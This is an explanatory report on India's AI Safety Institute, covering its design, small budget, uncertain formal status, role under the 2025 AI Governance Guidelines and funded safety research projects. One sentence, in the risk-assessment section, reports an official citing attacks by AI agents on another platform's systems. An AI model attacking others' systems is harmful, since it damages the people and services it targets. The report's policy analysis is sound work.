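# The IndiaAI Safety Institute's role in India's AI Governance Guidelines

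## What is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, and does it formally exist yet?

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is an Indian government initiative to coordinate research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads the government's work on AI, announced it on 30 January 2025 as a network. Its hub would sit inside a government programme, and universities, companies and public agencies would do much of the work. In November 2025 the government released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a non-binding framework that assigns the institute technical validation and safety research. Since May 2025, officials have described the institute as established, but in October 2026 a newspaper reported that one of them had referred to its "formal constitution" as still to come.

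AI safety institutes are usually state bodies that give a government its own technical expertise. They test AI models, study the risks and help officials write policy. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the idea to the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, AI companies had briefed officials on the risks of their most capable models, but at Bletchley they agreed to independent testing. Britain launched the first institute, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union had followed by mid-2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of institutes. India was not among the ten, though it joined a broader ministerial statement there. The institutes differ considerably in form. The American one started inside a standards agency, Singapore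 designated an existing university centre as its institute, and the EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. The mission has seven "pillars". Six fund computing power, Indian AI models, datasets, applications, skills and start-ups. The seventh, Safe and Trusted AI, funds research projects on responsible AI, as well as tools, checklists and guidelines.

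### The debate over its design

For most of 2024, it was an open question whether India should have an AI safety institute. Writing for the think tank Carnegie India in June, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that it should. They thought an institute could bring expertise to the safety pillar, where work on Indian tools had already begun, and would keep India in the international discussions it had joined at Bletchley. They also expected companies to support the idea, since national testing capacity might hold off burdensome regulation and make it easier to work across markets.

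Three months later, Chaudhuri (2024), then director of Carnegie India, talked to people in industry, government and civil society for *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* and found them divided over whether India should have an institute. Supporters wanted the Global South to help write safety norms that richer states would otherwise set alone, and they pointed out that the government might lack people who could test AI systems. Doubters, who included policymakers as well as companies, asked whether an institute would add another regulatory bureaucracy to a field that already involved many ministries. Some asked whether India was considering one only because the West wanted it to.

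Chaudhuri attributed much of the doubt to a belief that safety institutes make rules. The British institute had no regulatory powers, but a promise not to regulate would clearly make an Indian one easier to accept. Chaudhuri went further and suggested that India could avoid the word "institute" altogether. It could create a physical site with links to existing research communities, perhaps at a leading technology university, and leave regulation to the ministries.

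MeitY consulted industry and outside experts in October 2024. According to Civilsdaily's *What India's AI Safety Institute could do*, the plan then was for a body that would develop standards and frameworks without acting as a regulator. That same month, Sahiba's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2024) argued for the hub-and-spoke form that the government later chose, with start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies as the spokes. Sahiba, who works at the New Delhi think tank The Dialogue, also wanted the institute to be well funded and staffed by leading researchers who would continuously track new harms.

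Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of Parliament, then asked the government whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how it would select members. The written reply of 20 December 2024, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), does not answer either question. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, responded to the question's four parts together, reported progress under each pillar of the mission, and mentioned that the government had held a consultation on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model".

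### The announcement

Six weeks later the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute at a press event on the IndiaAI Mission. The press release, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), is mostly about the price of access to some 18,000 graphics processors and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. Its short section on the institute is in the future tense. The institute "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model, "incubated by IndiaAI Mission", and will do research that uses Indian datasets and suits the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published the next day, repeats this text.

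NeGD's official event page, *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), gives the institute's purpose as enabling researchers and developers to build tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety. The institute's role is therefore to support the people who build them. The ministry also pointed to eight research projects under the safety pillar, but it had given Parliament the same list in December, before the institute was announced. The projects are therefore evidence of the pillar's work but little evidence about the institute.

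Commentary in the following weeks continued to describe the institute as non-regulatory. Vision IAS's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), a digest of a newspaper article, presents it as a way to deal with AI risks without depending on rules that might soon be out of date.

### How the hub and the spokes are meant to work

In a hub-and-spoke design, a central office sets the agenda and assigns work to outside organisations, which carry it out with their own people. The January announcement left the details open. Most of what is known comes from a call for partners that IndiaAI, the division that runs the mission, published on 9 May 2025.

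Each partner is to create an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" on its own premises, and the cells together are to serve as the institute's "decentralised capacity". The hub assigns work to each cell based on the partner's expertise and the areas in which the partner has offered to help. According to fundsforNGOs, a grant-listing site that restated the terms, the hub also considers the make-up of the proposed cell and the institute's own work plan. The work covers safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, training, product development, testing, and metrology, the science of measurement.

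Almost any kind of Indian organisation could apply, including public and private universities, research institutes, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies. Universities and colleges needed a working laboratory that already had servers and project staff. Companies had to be at least 51 per cent owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin, and subsidiaries of foreign corporations were ineligible. Indian subsidiaries of foreign AI developers therefore cannot be spokes, although the institute could presumably deal with them in other ways.

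The government funds partners through conditional grants-in-aid. Kumar, in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, reported that a partner must cover at least half of a project's cost from its own resources and may not spend the government's share on hardware. Overheads and travel are capped. An expert with more than ten years in AI must lead the cell, which needs at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at MeitY in New Delhi.

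The arrangement is cheap for the government, which pays half and uses laboratories that already exist. Every partner also provides a technical person to work in the ministry. The design suits a country with many languages and very uneven conditions across sectors. A university that already works on speech in a regional language, or on crop advice for farmers, is better placed to find failures in those areas than an office in the capital.

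The same terms also create weaknesses. If ten partners signed up, the hub would have ten people on secondment and at least twenty more spread over ten sites, all employed by other organisations. The published terms do not provide for a permanent testing team. A government needs such a team when a company offers access to a new model for a few weeks before release, because the testers must already know their methods and have worked together. The ban on buying hardware may also limit testing, unless the mission's computing pillar supplies the processors. It is also unclear who would be responsible if one cell designed a test, another ran it, the hub passed the result to a ministry, and all three missed a dangerous flaw.

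How the model performs in practice is unknown. IndiaAI extended the deadline for applications from 9 June to 9 July 2025, but no public list of the partners it selected can be found, so it is unclear whether any cells are working.

### Budget

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, which the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented on 30 March 2026, includes the mission's budget. MeitY gave the committee these five-year allocations. One crore is ten million rupees, and the shares are calculated from the ministry's figures.

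| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (Indian AI models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
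| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The safety pillar gets about 0.2% of the mission's budget, a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads and contingency. The pillar's share averages roughly ₹4 crore a year over five years. The table has no separate line for the institute, so on these figures its hub, the grants to its partners and the pillar's research projects would all have to share that sum. These figures may be out of date, because the cabinet approved the total ten months before the minister announced the institute. The government may since have moved money to the institute, but no separate budget for it can be traced.

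The committee heard MeitY five times between January 2025 and January 2026, but the ministry's summary of the safety pillar in the committee's report mentions only projects, tools, checklists and guidelines, not an institute. This omission is weak evidence that the institute doesn't formally exist, because the sentence is nearly identical to one in a parliamentary reply from December 2024, before the institute was announced. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026) doesn't mention the institute either. It highlights recommendations on data centres, AI courses, age restrictions on some platforms and a possible law against the misuse of AI. That omission is also weak evidence, because the summary condenses a very long report into about a page.

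### Established, or still to be constituted?

Official statements about the institute's status are inconsistent. In its May 2025 call for partners, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established". A government statement quoted in The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026* also describes it as established, and the Guidelines of November 2025 describe it as recently established. Yet in a February 2026 backgrounder, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, listed it among "new institutions" that the Guidelines were establishing, alongside an inter-ministerial group that did not yet exist. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already working.

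Doubts about the institute were public by 1 October 2026, when the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Six days later, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer and a senior MeitY official, spoke at a trade congress in New Delhi. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), he said that 13 projects were in place under the safety pillar and that the mission intended to add more "following the formal constitution of the AI Safety Institute".

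Those words are the reporter's paraphrase, and "following" could conceivably refer to something that had already happened, but the number of projects makes that less likely. The pillar had reached 13 projects a year earlier, when the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five in addition to the first eight, and it had not grown since. In October 2026, the mission was probably still waiting for the institute to be constituted before expanding the work.

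The government does publicise such steps. MeitY constituted the AI Governance and Economic Group, the inter-ministerial body that now coordinates AI policy, on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), an official notice, sets out the group's role. No comparable order or notice for the institute can be found publicly, either from before Shrivastava's remarks or from the two months after them, and neither can a named director, a staff list or premises. An internal order could exist that no one outside the ministry has seen, but then it would be odd for the mission's second-ranking official to speak as Shrivastava did.

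The conflicting statements are easier to reconcile if "established" means only that MeitY has announced the institute, given it a mandate and invited partners in its name, all of which has happened. The public record does not show that the institute has its own legal form. Neither the announcement nor the call for partners cites a statute, a registration or a founding order, and applicants had to send questions to a ministry email address. For now, the institute's known leaders are those of its parent programme, the IndiaAI Mission, whose leadership changed in June 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reported that Saurabh Vijay, the chief executive of the authority that runs India's national identity numbers, had joined as head of the mission, with Sudeep Shrivastava as chief operating officer.

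## Where did the January 2025 report and the final Guidelines place the institute?

The first draft of India's AI governance framework, published by a government subcommittee on 6 January 2025, recommended a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY to handle the technical side of AI policy. It did not recommend a safety institute, which the minister announced 24 days later. The final Guidelines, released in November, leave out the Secretariat and give much of its role to the institute. They assign some of its other duties to different bodies, but don't say who should run a national database of AI incidents, one of the most important of those duties.

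### From the draft to the Guidelines

The framework began with an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's senior adviser on science. A subcommittee of that group, which Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) dates to 9 November 2023, wrote the draft. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the subcommittee. MeitY first asked for comments by 27 January 2025, but the consultation ran until 27 February, according to IndiaAI. Public bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions.

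In July 2025 MeitY formed a drafting committee, also chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Five of the eleven people listed in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* came from MeitY or IndiaAI, including Kalika Bali, an adviser to the mission's safety pillar. Another member, Amlan Mohanty, had joined Bharadwaj in 2024 in arguing for an Indian safety institute. The committee did not explain why it gave the institute work that the subcommittee had intended for a Secretariat, but several of its members clearly knew the institute's parent programme well.

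The government released the final Guidelines on 5 November 2025. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report reposted by LexisNexis, called them a "significantly changed revision" of the January report.

### The Technical Secretariat

The subcommittee wanted a permanent committee of ministries and regulators to coordinate AI policy, with some members from industry and universities. The Secretariat would be its technical adviser and the focal point for its work. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* reproduces the recommendations almost in full. They gave the Secretariat four main jobs:

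- build an overall picture of India's AI ecosystem
- set up, house and operate a database of AI incidents
- persuade companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency, with further baseline commitments for very capable or widely used systems
- examine whether technical measures could reduce AI risks.

According to Rishikaa and Singh's (2025) law-firm summary, *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, the Secretariat would also follow new developments and look for gaps in regulation and in the government's own capacity.

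The Secretariat would have been an office of civil servants and advisers rather than a laboratory. According to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary by a US–India business group, its staff would be existing MeitY officials, recruits from outside the civil service, young professionals and consultants. The group welcomed the plan because it thought the ministry lacked the staff to do the work. The subcommittee advised against giving either the Secretariat or the coordination committee a statutory basis at that stage.

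MeitY was already considering a safety institute when the subcommittee's report appeared, but the two projects seem to have proceeded separately. *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Sridhar, 2025) mentioned the ministry's interest in an institute as separate news. As late as September, Nandi (2025), writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research, listed the proposed institute alongside the coordination committee, the Secretariat and the incident database. At that point, a reader could reasonably have expected India to have both an institute and a Secretariat.

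Respondents to the consultation worried about the Secretariat's independence. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation that works on digital rights, accepted that making the Secretariat a statutory body would need more analysis, but wanted other checks in its place (Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha, 2025, *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations*). It argued that officials would need safeguards for their autonomy if the Secretariat sat within MeitY. It also saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which the companies under scrutiny come to shape the rules, in the plan to bring in experts from industry. It suggested capping the share of industry representatives, requiring experts to disclose their affiliations and giving civil society a place in the Secretariat.

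An opinion article in the newspaper Mint, carried by Magzter, instead criticized the subcommittee for calling for a whole-of-government approach and then proposing a central committee with a secretariat.

Moving the technical work to the institute left the question of independence open, because the institute is also under MeitY and the ministry chooses its outside partners.

### Who does what under the Guidelines

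Under the final Guidelines, a small AI Governance Group (AIGG), made up of ministries, regulators and government advisers, would decide and coordinate policy. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise it on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and developments abroad. The institute would give both bodies technical expertise, including risk assessments and updates on whether companies were complying. Regulators would monitor harms in their own sectors and enforce the law, while MeitY would keep overall responsibility for AI.

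Suppose a bank's AI system unfairly rejects loan applicants from one region. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, would take the lead and decide whether to act against the bank. The institute could give the RBI a method for measuring the bias, but the Guidelines give the institute no power to demand access to the model or stop the bank from using it. If insurers and employers had similar problems, the AIGG could coordinate a response, with TPEC advising on whether the law needed to change.

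Some regulators had begun this work before the institute had a place in the framework. An RBI committee's August 2025 report proposed a tiered system for reporting AI failures in finance, and the drafting committee took its seven guiding principles from that report. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body, had issued a voluntary standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems. The institute may therefore be most useful in sectors whose regulators have little technical expertise, or on risks that cross several sectors.

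The table compares the Secretariat's proposed duties with the arrangements in the Guidelines.

| Secretariat's duty in the January 2025 report | Who has it in the Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Technical advice to the inter-ministerial body | The institute and TPEC |
| Coordination | AIGG for policy; the institute for safety issues |
| Following new developments | Mainly TPEC; the institute also does forecasting research |
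| Finding gaps in regulation | AIGG, TPEC and the institute |
| Examining technical measures | The institute for safety tools; AIGG and TPEC for identifying AI-generated content |
| Securing voluntary commitments | No named owner, though the institute supports voluntary efforts |
| Building a picture of the AI ecosystem | No named owner |
| Operating the incident database | No named owner |

The institute inherited the largest share of the advisory work, but little of that work belongs to it alone. For instance, the Guidelines assign three bodies to look for gaps in regulation but do not explain how to divide the task. The committee also wanted regulators to understand better how developers, deployers and users of AI depend on one another, but it did not ask any particular body to study this. The institute can advise companies on reducing risks and report on their compliance, but no one is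 responsible for getting them to make voluntary commitments.

### The incident database

The drafting committee kept the subcommittee's idea of an incident database. In its design, a national system would collect data from smaller databases that sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies could run in a common format. Organisations could report their own incidents confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Over time, the reports would show which harms AI was causing in India and help the government classify risks. The action plan schedules the groundwork for the short term and the working database for the medium term.

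But the committee did not name an operator. It mentioned the institute only as a possible user of the incident reports, saying that police and other law enforcement agencies "may" work with the institute and TPEC to turn the reports into risk frameworks for sensitive sectors such as telecoms, energy and nuclear power.

Later government documents did not fill the gap. In January 2026 the Principal Scientific Adviser's office published a white paper on AI governance. New Kerala (2026) reported that it gave the institute the job of testing and evaluating AI systems and called for a national incident database. According to the Lokmat Times, public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society organisations would submit reports, but neither account identifies who would receive them. The Press Information Bureau's February summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommends a national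 reporting mechanism, also without naming an operator. *AI Incident Reporting*, from Ravindran's own research centre at IIT Madras, CeRAI, discusses who should be responsible for acknowledging and managing incidents and proposes a governance structure for a database.

One candidate is the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cybersecurity incidents. It already requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, so it has legal powers and an established reporting system. Those powers could also discourage companies from volunteering embarrassing failures. The institute has no enforcement powers, so it would fit the committee's no-penalty approach better, but its parent pillar's budget is so small that it is hard to see how the institute could run a national service.

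The choice matters for the institute even if another body gets the job. The committee wanted India's risk framework to be based on evidence of actual harm in the country. Without reliable access to the incident reports, the institute would have to rely largely on its own tests and published research for its risk assessments.

The Centre for Internet & Society had objected to the original plan on more basic grounds, arguing that a database records harm after it has happened, whereas a risk assessment can take place before deployment. The centre also doubted that public bodies, which often use AI systems developed by others, would know enough about them to report the risks well. It proposed starting the database with risks that researchers and civil society had already documented. The Guidelines partly address the first objection by also giving the institute a role in testing and risk assessment,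 but they do not make testing before deployment a general requirement.

### Main body or one adviser among several?

The drafting committee called the institute the "main body responsible for guiding" the safe development and use of AI in India. But a table in the same document lists it as an advisory body, alongside TPEC, the government think tank NITI Aayog and the Principal Scientific Adviser's office. These bodies are meant to brief and advise the AIGG. The suggested list of AIGG members includes NITI Aayog and the adviser's office but not the institute.

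The action plan does not assign the institute any task either. This omission is weaker evidence of a minor role, because the plan assigns hardly any tasks to anyone. Several of the tasks, such as developing a risk framework and publishing common standards, closely match the institute's functions. The preface also gives the institute a general role in carrying out the plan, as the source of technical validation and safety research.

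The most plausible reading is that the institute is the main technical body for AI safety, and that "guiding" means giving expert advice. But the committee also wanted bodies such as the institute to issue guidance notes, model codes or "master circulars" explaining how existing laws apply to AI. In India, a master circular is usually a regulator's consolidated statement of its rules on a subject, so the institute would be doing something close to regulatory work without a regulator's authority. Companies would probably take the institute's circulars seriously, but they could not bind the RBI or a court, and a regulator might interpret the law differently.

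### What the government set up in 2026

In April 2026 MeitY created the two bodies above the institute. The inter-ministerial group became the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Its wider name reflects a recommendation in the government's Economic Survey that a coordinating authority should consider AI's effects on jobs and social stability. The government chose the minister for electronics and IT as chair and the ministry's junior minister as vice-chair, although the drafting committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair.

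Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that MeitY announced TPEC on 13 April. Its members include professors from IIT Madras and IIT Gandhinagar, as well as industry representatives. Digital Watch's *India forms expert committee to support AI governance framework* reports that the ministry's secretary, its top civil servant, chairs the committee.

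A minister can probably get other ministries to act more easily than a scientific adviser can. But MeitY now leads the policy group and the expert committee, and it runs the programme that contains the institute and funds Indian AI models. If the institute found a serious flaw in one of those models, its warning would go to bodies led by the ministry that had paid for the model. The concern about autonomy that the Centre for Internet & Society raised over the Secretariat therefore also applies to the present arrangement, perhaps more strongly.

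The public announcements of AIGEG and TPEC do not mention the institute. MeitY's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee* describes TPEC as a standing source of technical, policy and strategic expertise for AIGEG, and the AIGEG announcement also names TPEC as its support. These are short notices, and the underlying orders could contain more. But neither notice provides a way for the institute's risk assessments to reach policymakers, although the Guidelines made such assessments part of its job.

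### The delayed consultation paper

New regulation could change the institute's position. The drafting committee had concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within 30 days that would "form the basis for the regulations on AI". Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported that he wanted to combine law with technical solutions and expected industry to do most of the regulating. He called safety the most important point, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). By 23 October he had gone further, saying that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

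The paper was still delayed on 6 December. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

In his reported remarks, Vaishnaw does not say what he intends for the institute. If a law required companies to test powerful models before release, the institute would be an obvious choice to set the tests and check the results. It would then need a legal right to obtain information and access models. Parliament could equally give that work to a new regulator or to CERT-In. The Guidelines suggest a smaller change, since the drafting committee expected sectoral regulators to enforce any voluntary measures that later became mandatory.

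Vaishnaw also announced that only companies on an approved list would be able to bid for government AI projects. If the institute vetted those companies, it could gain practical influence even without a new law, but he did not say who would do the vetting.

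## What was the institute asked to do, and what has been done?

The drafting committee suggested ten functions for the institute, which fall roughly into four tasks: assessing risks, drafting standards, supporting research suited to India, and working with institutes abroad. The most visible work so far is a set of 13 research projects, but IndiaAI had invited proposals for all of them before the minister announced the institute. The institute does not appear to have published a risk framework, a test report or a draft standard.

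The table groups the ten functions in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* under the four tasks.

| Task | Functions | Mainly for | Known output by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Analyse new risks and gaps in regulation; forecast AI's effects on areas such as privacy and jobs; brief the inter-ministerial group and its expert committee; coordinate with agencies on safety | Policymakers and regulators | None found |
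| Standards | Draft guidelines, codes, standards, metrics and test methods; advise on voluntary measures | Companies and regulators | None found |
| Research and tools | Promote safety tools; form public–private partnerships to develop tools, including for law enforcement; run training | Developers, officials and police | 13 projects funded by the Safe and Trusted AI pillar |
| International work | Represent India in forums such as the network of safety institutes | The government | None found |

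### Risk assessment

The committee wanted the institute to test AI systems and advise policymakers and companies on the risks. It did not specify which systems to test, or whether to test them before or after release.

The main product would be a risk framework for India, a way of classifying AI risks so that regulators know where to ask for more safeguards. The action plan lists it as a short-term priority. As a starting point, the committee named six categories of risk:

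- malicious use, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and tampering with a model's training data
- bias and discrimination, as when inaccurate data costs someone a job
- lack of transparency, such as using personal data to build a system without consent
- systemic risks, including disruption when a few suppliers dominate the market
- loss of control over AI systems, which could threaten public order and safety
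- threats to national security, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and autonomous weapons.

It also called for the framework to take account of vulnerable groups, particularly children, because recommendation algorithms can exploit their attention, and women, because they are the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

The committee drew these categories from existing literature but wanted the framework to rest on evidence of actual harm in India. That approach works for fraud or bias, where an analyst can count many similar cases, but works badly for loss of control, because a government can't wait for a record of such incidents before it prepares for them. For that risk, the committee recommended measures that don't depend on incident data: human review at critical decision points, automatic circuit breakers where systems act too fast for people to intervene (as in high-speed trading),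 and regular testing in critical sectors. The framework would therefore need the institute's own tests and forecasts as well as incident reports.

A database of past harm in India would also have given little warning of two recent developments abroad. According to Business Standard, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission argued for proper regulation and guardrails in October 2026, citing Mythos, a restricted model from the American company Anthropic, and attacks by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI platform.

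Law enforcement agencies are also meant to use the institute's advice on incident reports. For example, the institute might show a cybercrime unit how to tell whether a series of complaints about cloned voices involves a single tool. That work needs a steady supply of reports, which depends on the planned national incident database. In September 2026, Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* reported that the government was tightening its norms for reporting incidents, which could eventually help.

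Eleven months after the committee recommended an India-specific framework, industry experts were still asking for one. According to Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), they wanted it to address deepfakes and cyberattacks and to combine voluntary and binding measures. Their request is some evidence that the institute had not yet issued a framework.

Defence may be further ahead. In October 2026 an Indian member of Parliament told a UN committee that India had developed a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of military AI, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. It is unclear whether the institute had any part in it.

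### Standards and legal guidance

A technical standard turns a general aim, such as fairness, into something that different laboratories can measure in the same way. The committee wanted the institute to work with regulators and other agencies to draft standards, along with the metrics and test methods needed to apply them. Companies could then use them to check their own systems, and auditors could use them for certification.

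Two other bodies already do similar work. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) is the national standards body, and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) sets technical standards for telecoms. The Guidelines make both responsible for standardising tests and for developing standards on risk taxonomies and certification. Both are also meant to work with standards bodies abroad. Their responsibilities therefore overlap with three of the institute's four tasks.

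BIS has a considerable head start. The Guidelines list 26 AI and data standards that it had already published, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. All 26 are Indian versions of international standards. BIS was working on five more, including one on benchmarking the quality of AI systems. TEC had issued its voluntary fairness standard and published a draft format for recording AI incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. It was also developing another standard, on robustness.

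The word "draft" may mean that the institute would develop and try out test methods, and BIS or TEC would turn the successful ones into formal standards. The institute would probably be most useful on problems that international standards don't cover in detail, such as testing a model whose users mix Hindi and English in one sentence. The committee did not explain how the institute would hand over a draft, or who would decide if the institute and BIS disagreed about a method.

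TEC can also get research directly. The Press Information Bureau lists it as a partner in three of the first eight projects under the safety pillar. In one, it is working with the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Delhi on a three-step certification process: assess the risk of bias, prepare the metrics, and test for bias. This work is close to the AI Safety Institute's intended job, and it was under way before the AI Safety Institute existed even in name.

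Two annexes to the Guidelines show what the institute's guidance on existing laws might contain. For example, they match impersonation by deepfake with the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and misleading advertisements for AI services with the Consumer Protection Act. The committee also pointed to possible gaps in existing laws. It wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing AI models that analyse radiology images.

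The action plan's short-term items also included a circular bringing these rules together, but the institute does not appear to have issued one. New rules could soon make such a circular out of date. In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said India needed a "well-calibrated set of rules" (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

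### Research for Indian conditions

The funded projects are the strongest evidence of practical work. IndiaAI selected the first eight from more than 2,000 proposals in October 2024, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024). It opened a second call on 10 December 2024, received over 400 proposals and chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). In the table, IIT means Indian Institute of Technology and NIT means National Institute of Technology.

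| Subject | Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| **First round, 2024** | | |
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Make generative models "forget" chosen material with little loss of performance |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Generate data and adjust training to reduce bias |
| Bias in health care | NIT Raipur | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Interpret human activity in crowds for security purposes |
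| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Train models across separate datasets in ways that resist attack |
| Fairness certification | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Build tools for a three-step certification process |
| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | Create an open-source toolkit, ParakhAI, that involves citizens in audits |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Find and fill gaps in tests of large language models |
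| **Second round, 2025** | | |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Build Saakshya, a detection and governance framework |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic services | Detect fake audio and video and forged signatures |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Detect cloned voices in real time |
| Gender bias | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Create public benchmarks for language models used in farming |
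| Security testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Build Anvil, a tool that probes generative AI for weaknesses |

Several of these projects have practical partners. The forensic service in Himachal Pradesh could presumably use the detection tool in real cases, and the farming project deals with a problem that a foreign laboratory would be unlikely to study. Four projects are mainly about bias and three about deepfakes, but none is mainly about loss of control or systemic risk. Anvil is the closest to the institute's general testing role.

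The October 2025 release on the second round does not mention the institute, which was supposed to take on this kind of work later. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser said that universities and companies would join the institute's hub and carry out projects under the safety pillar.

The official lists describe the projects' aims but not their findings, though the teams may well have published papers or software of their own. In October 2026 Shrivastava referred to 13 projects "in place", which doesn't make clear whether any had finished. The funding is modest. Even if the pillar's entire five-year allocation went to these 13 projects, each would get about ₹1.6 crore (₹16 million) on average.

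Official descriptions of the work are sometimes out of date. In March 2026, New India Samachar still counted eight projects and listed deepfake detection among the topics under evaluation, five months after IndiaAI had chosen three projects on that topic. The same page describes the institute as already at work, so that description deserves some caution.

### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

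Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, was more critical at the congress where Shrivastava spoke. According to Business Standard, he said that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark" and that scientific models did not use any benchmark developed independently in the country. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Vatsa's own institution leads or shares two of the 13 projects.

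That claim is too strong if taken literally. In 2024, researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere released IndiBias, a benchmark in English and Hindi that measures social biases in language models, including bias about caste and religion. An IIT Bombay team released BharatBBQ in 2025, which uses questions in eight languages to test for bias. The drafting committee counted bias among its six main risks, though some researchers might classify these as fairness benchmarks rather than safety benchmarks.

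A narrower version of Vatsa's complaint is more plausible. A benchmark has little influence unless developers use it. Two academic datasets on bias also don't show whether a model would help with a cyberattack when asked in Tamil, or give dangerous medical advice in Bengali. TEC's fairness standard sets out a procedure for assessing systems but doesn't provide a shared set of test questions. The farming project could produce another Indian benchmark, but it would also be about bias.

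The institute could choose the best existing datasets, pay for speakers of more languages to extend them, and publish regular results for widely used models, all without any legal powers. The committee had already recommended better access to evaluation datasets and to computing power for safety tests. Some test questions would have to stay private, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

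### International work

The committee wanted the institute to "anchor" India's part in international forums, and named the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. The network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, a month after the Guidelines came out. India was not among the countries that agreed to form the network in 2024, and it is unclear whether India has joined since. The Guidelines make the institute India's representative but do not say that India is a member.

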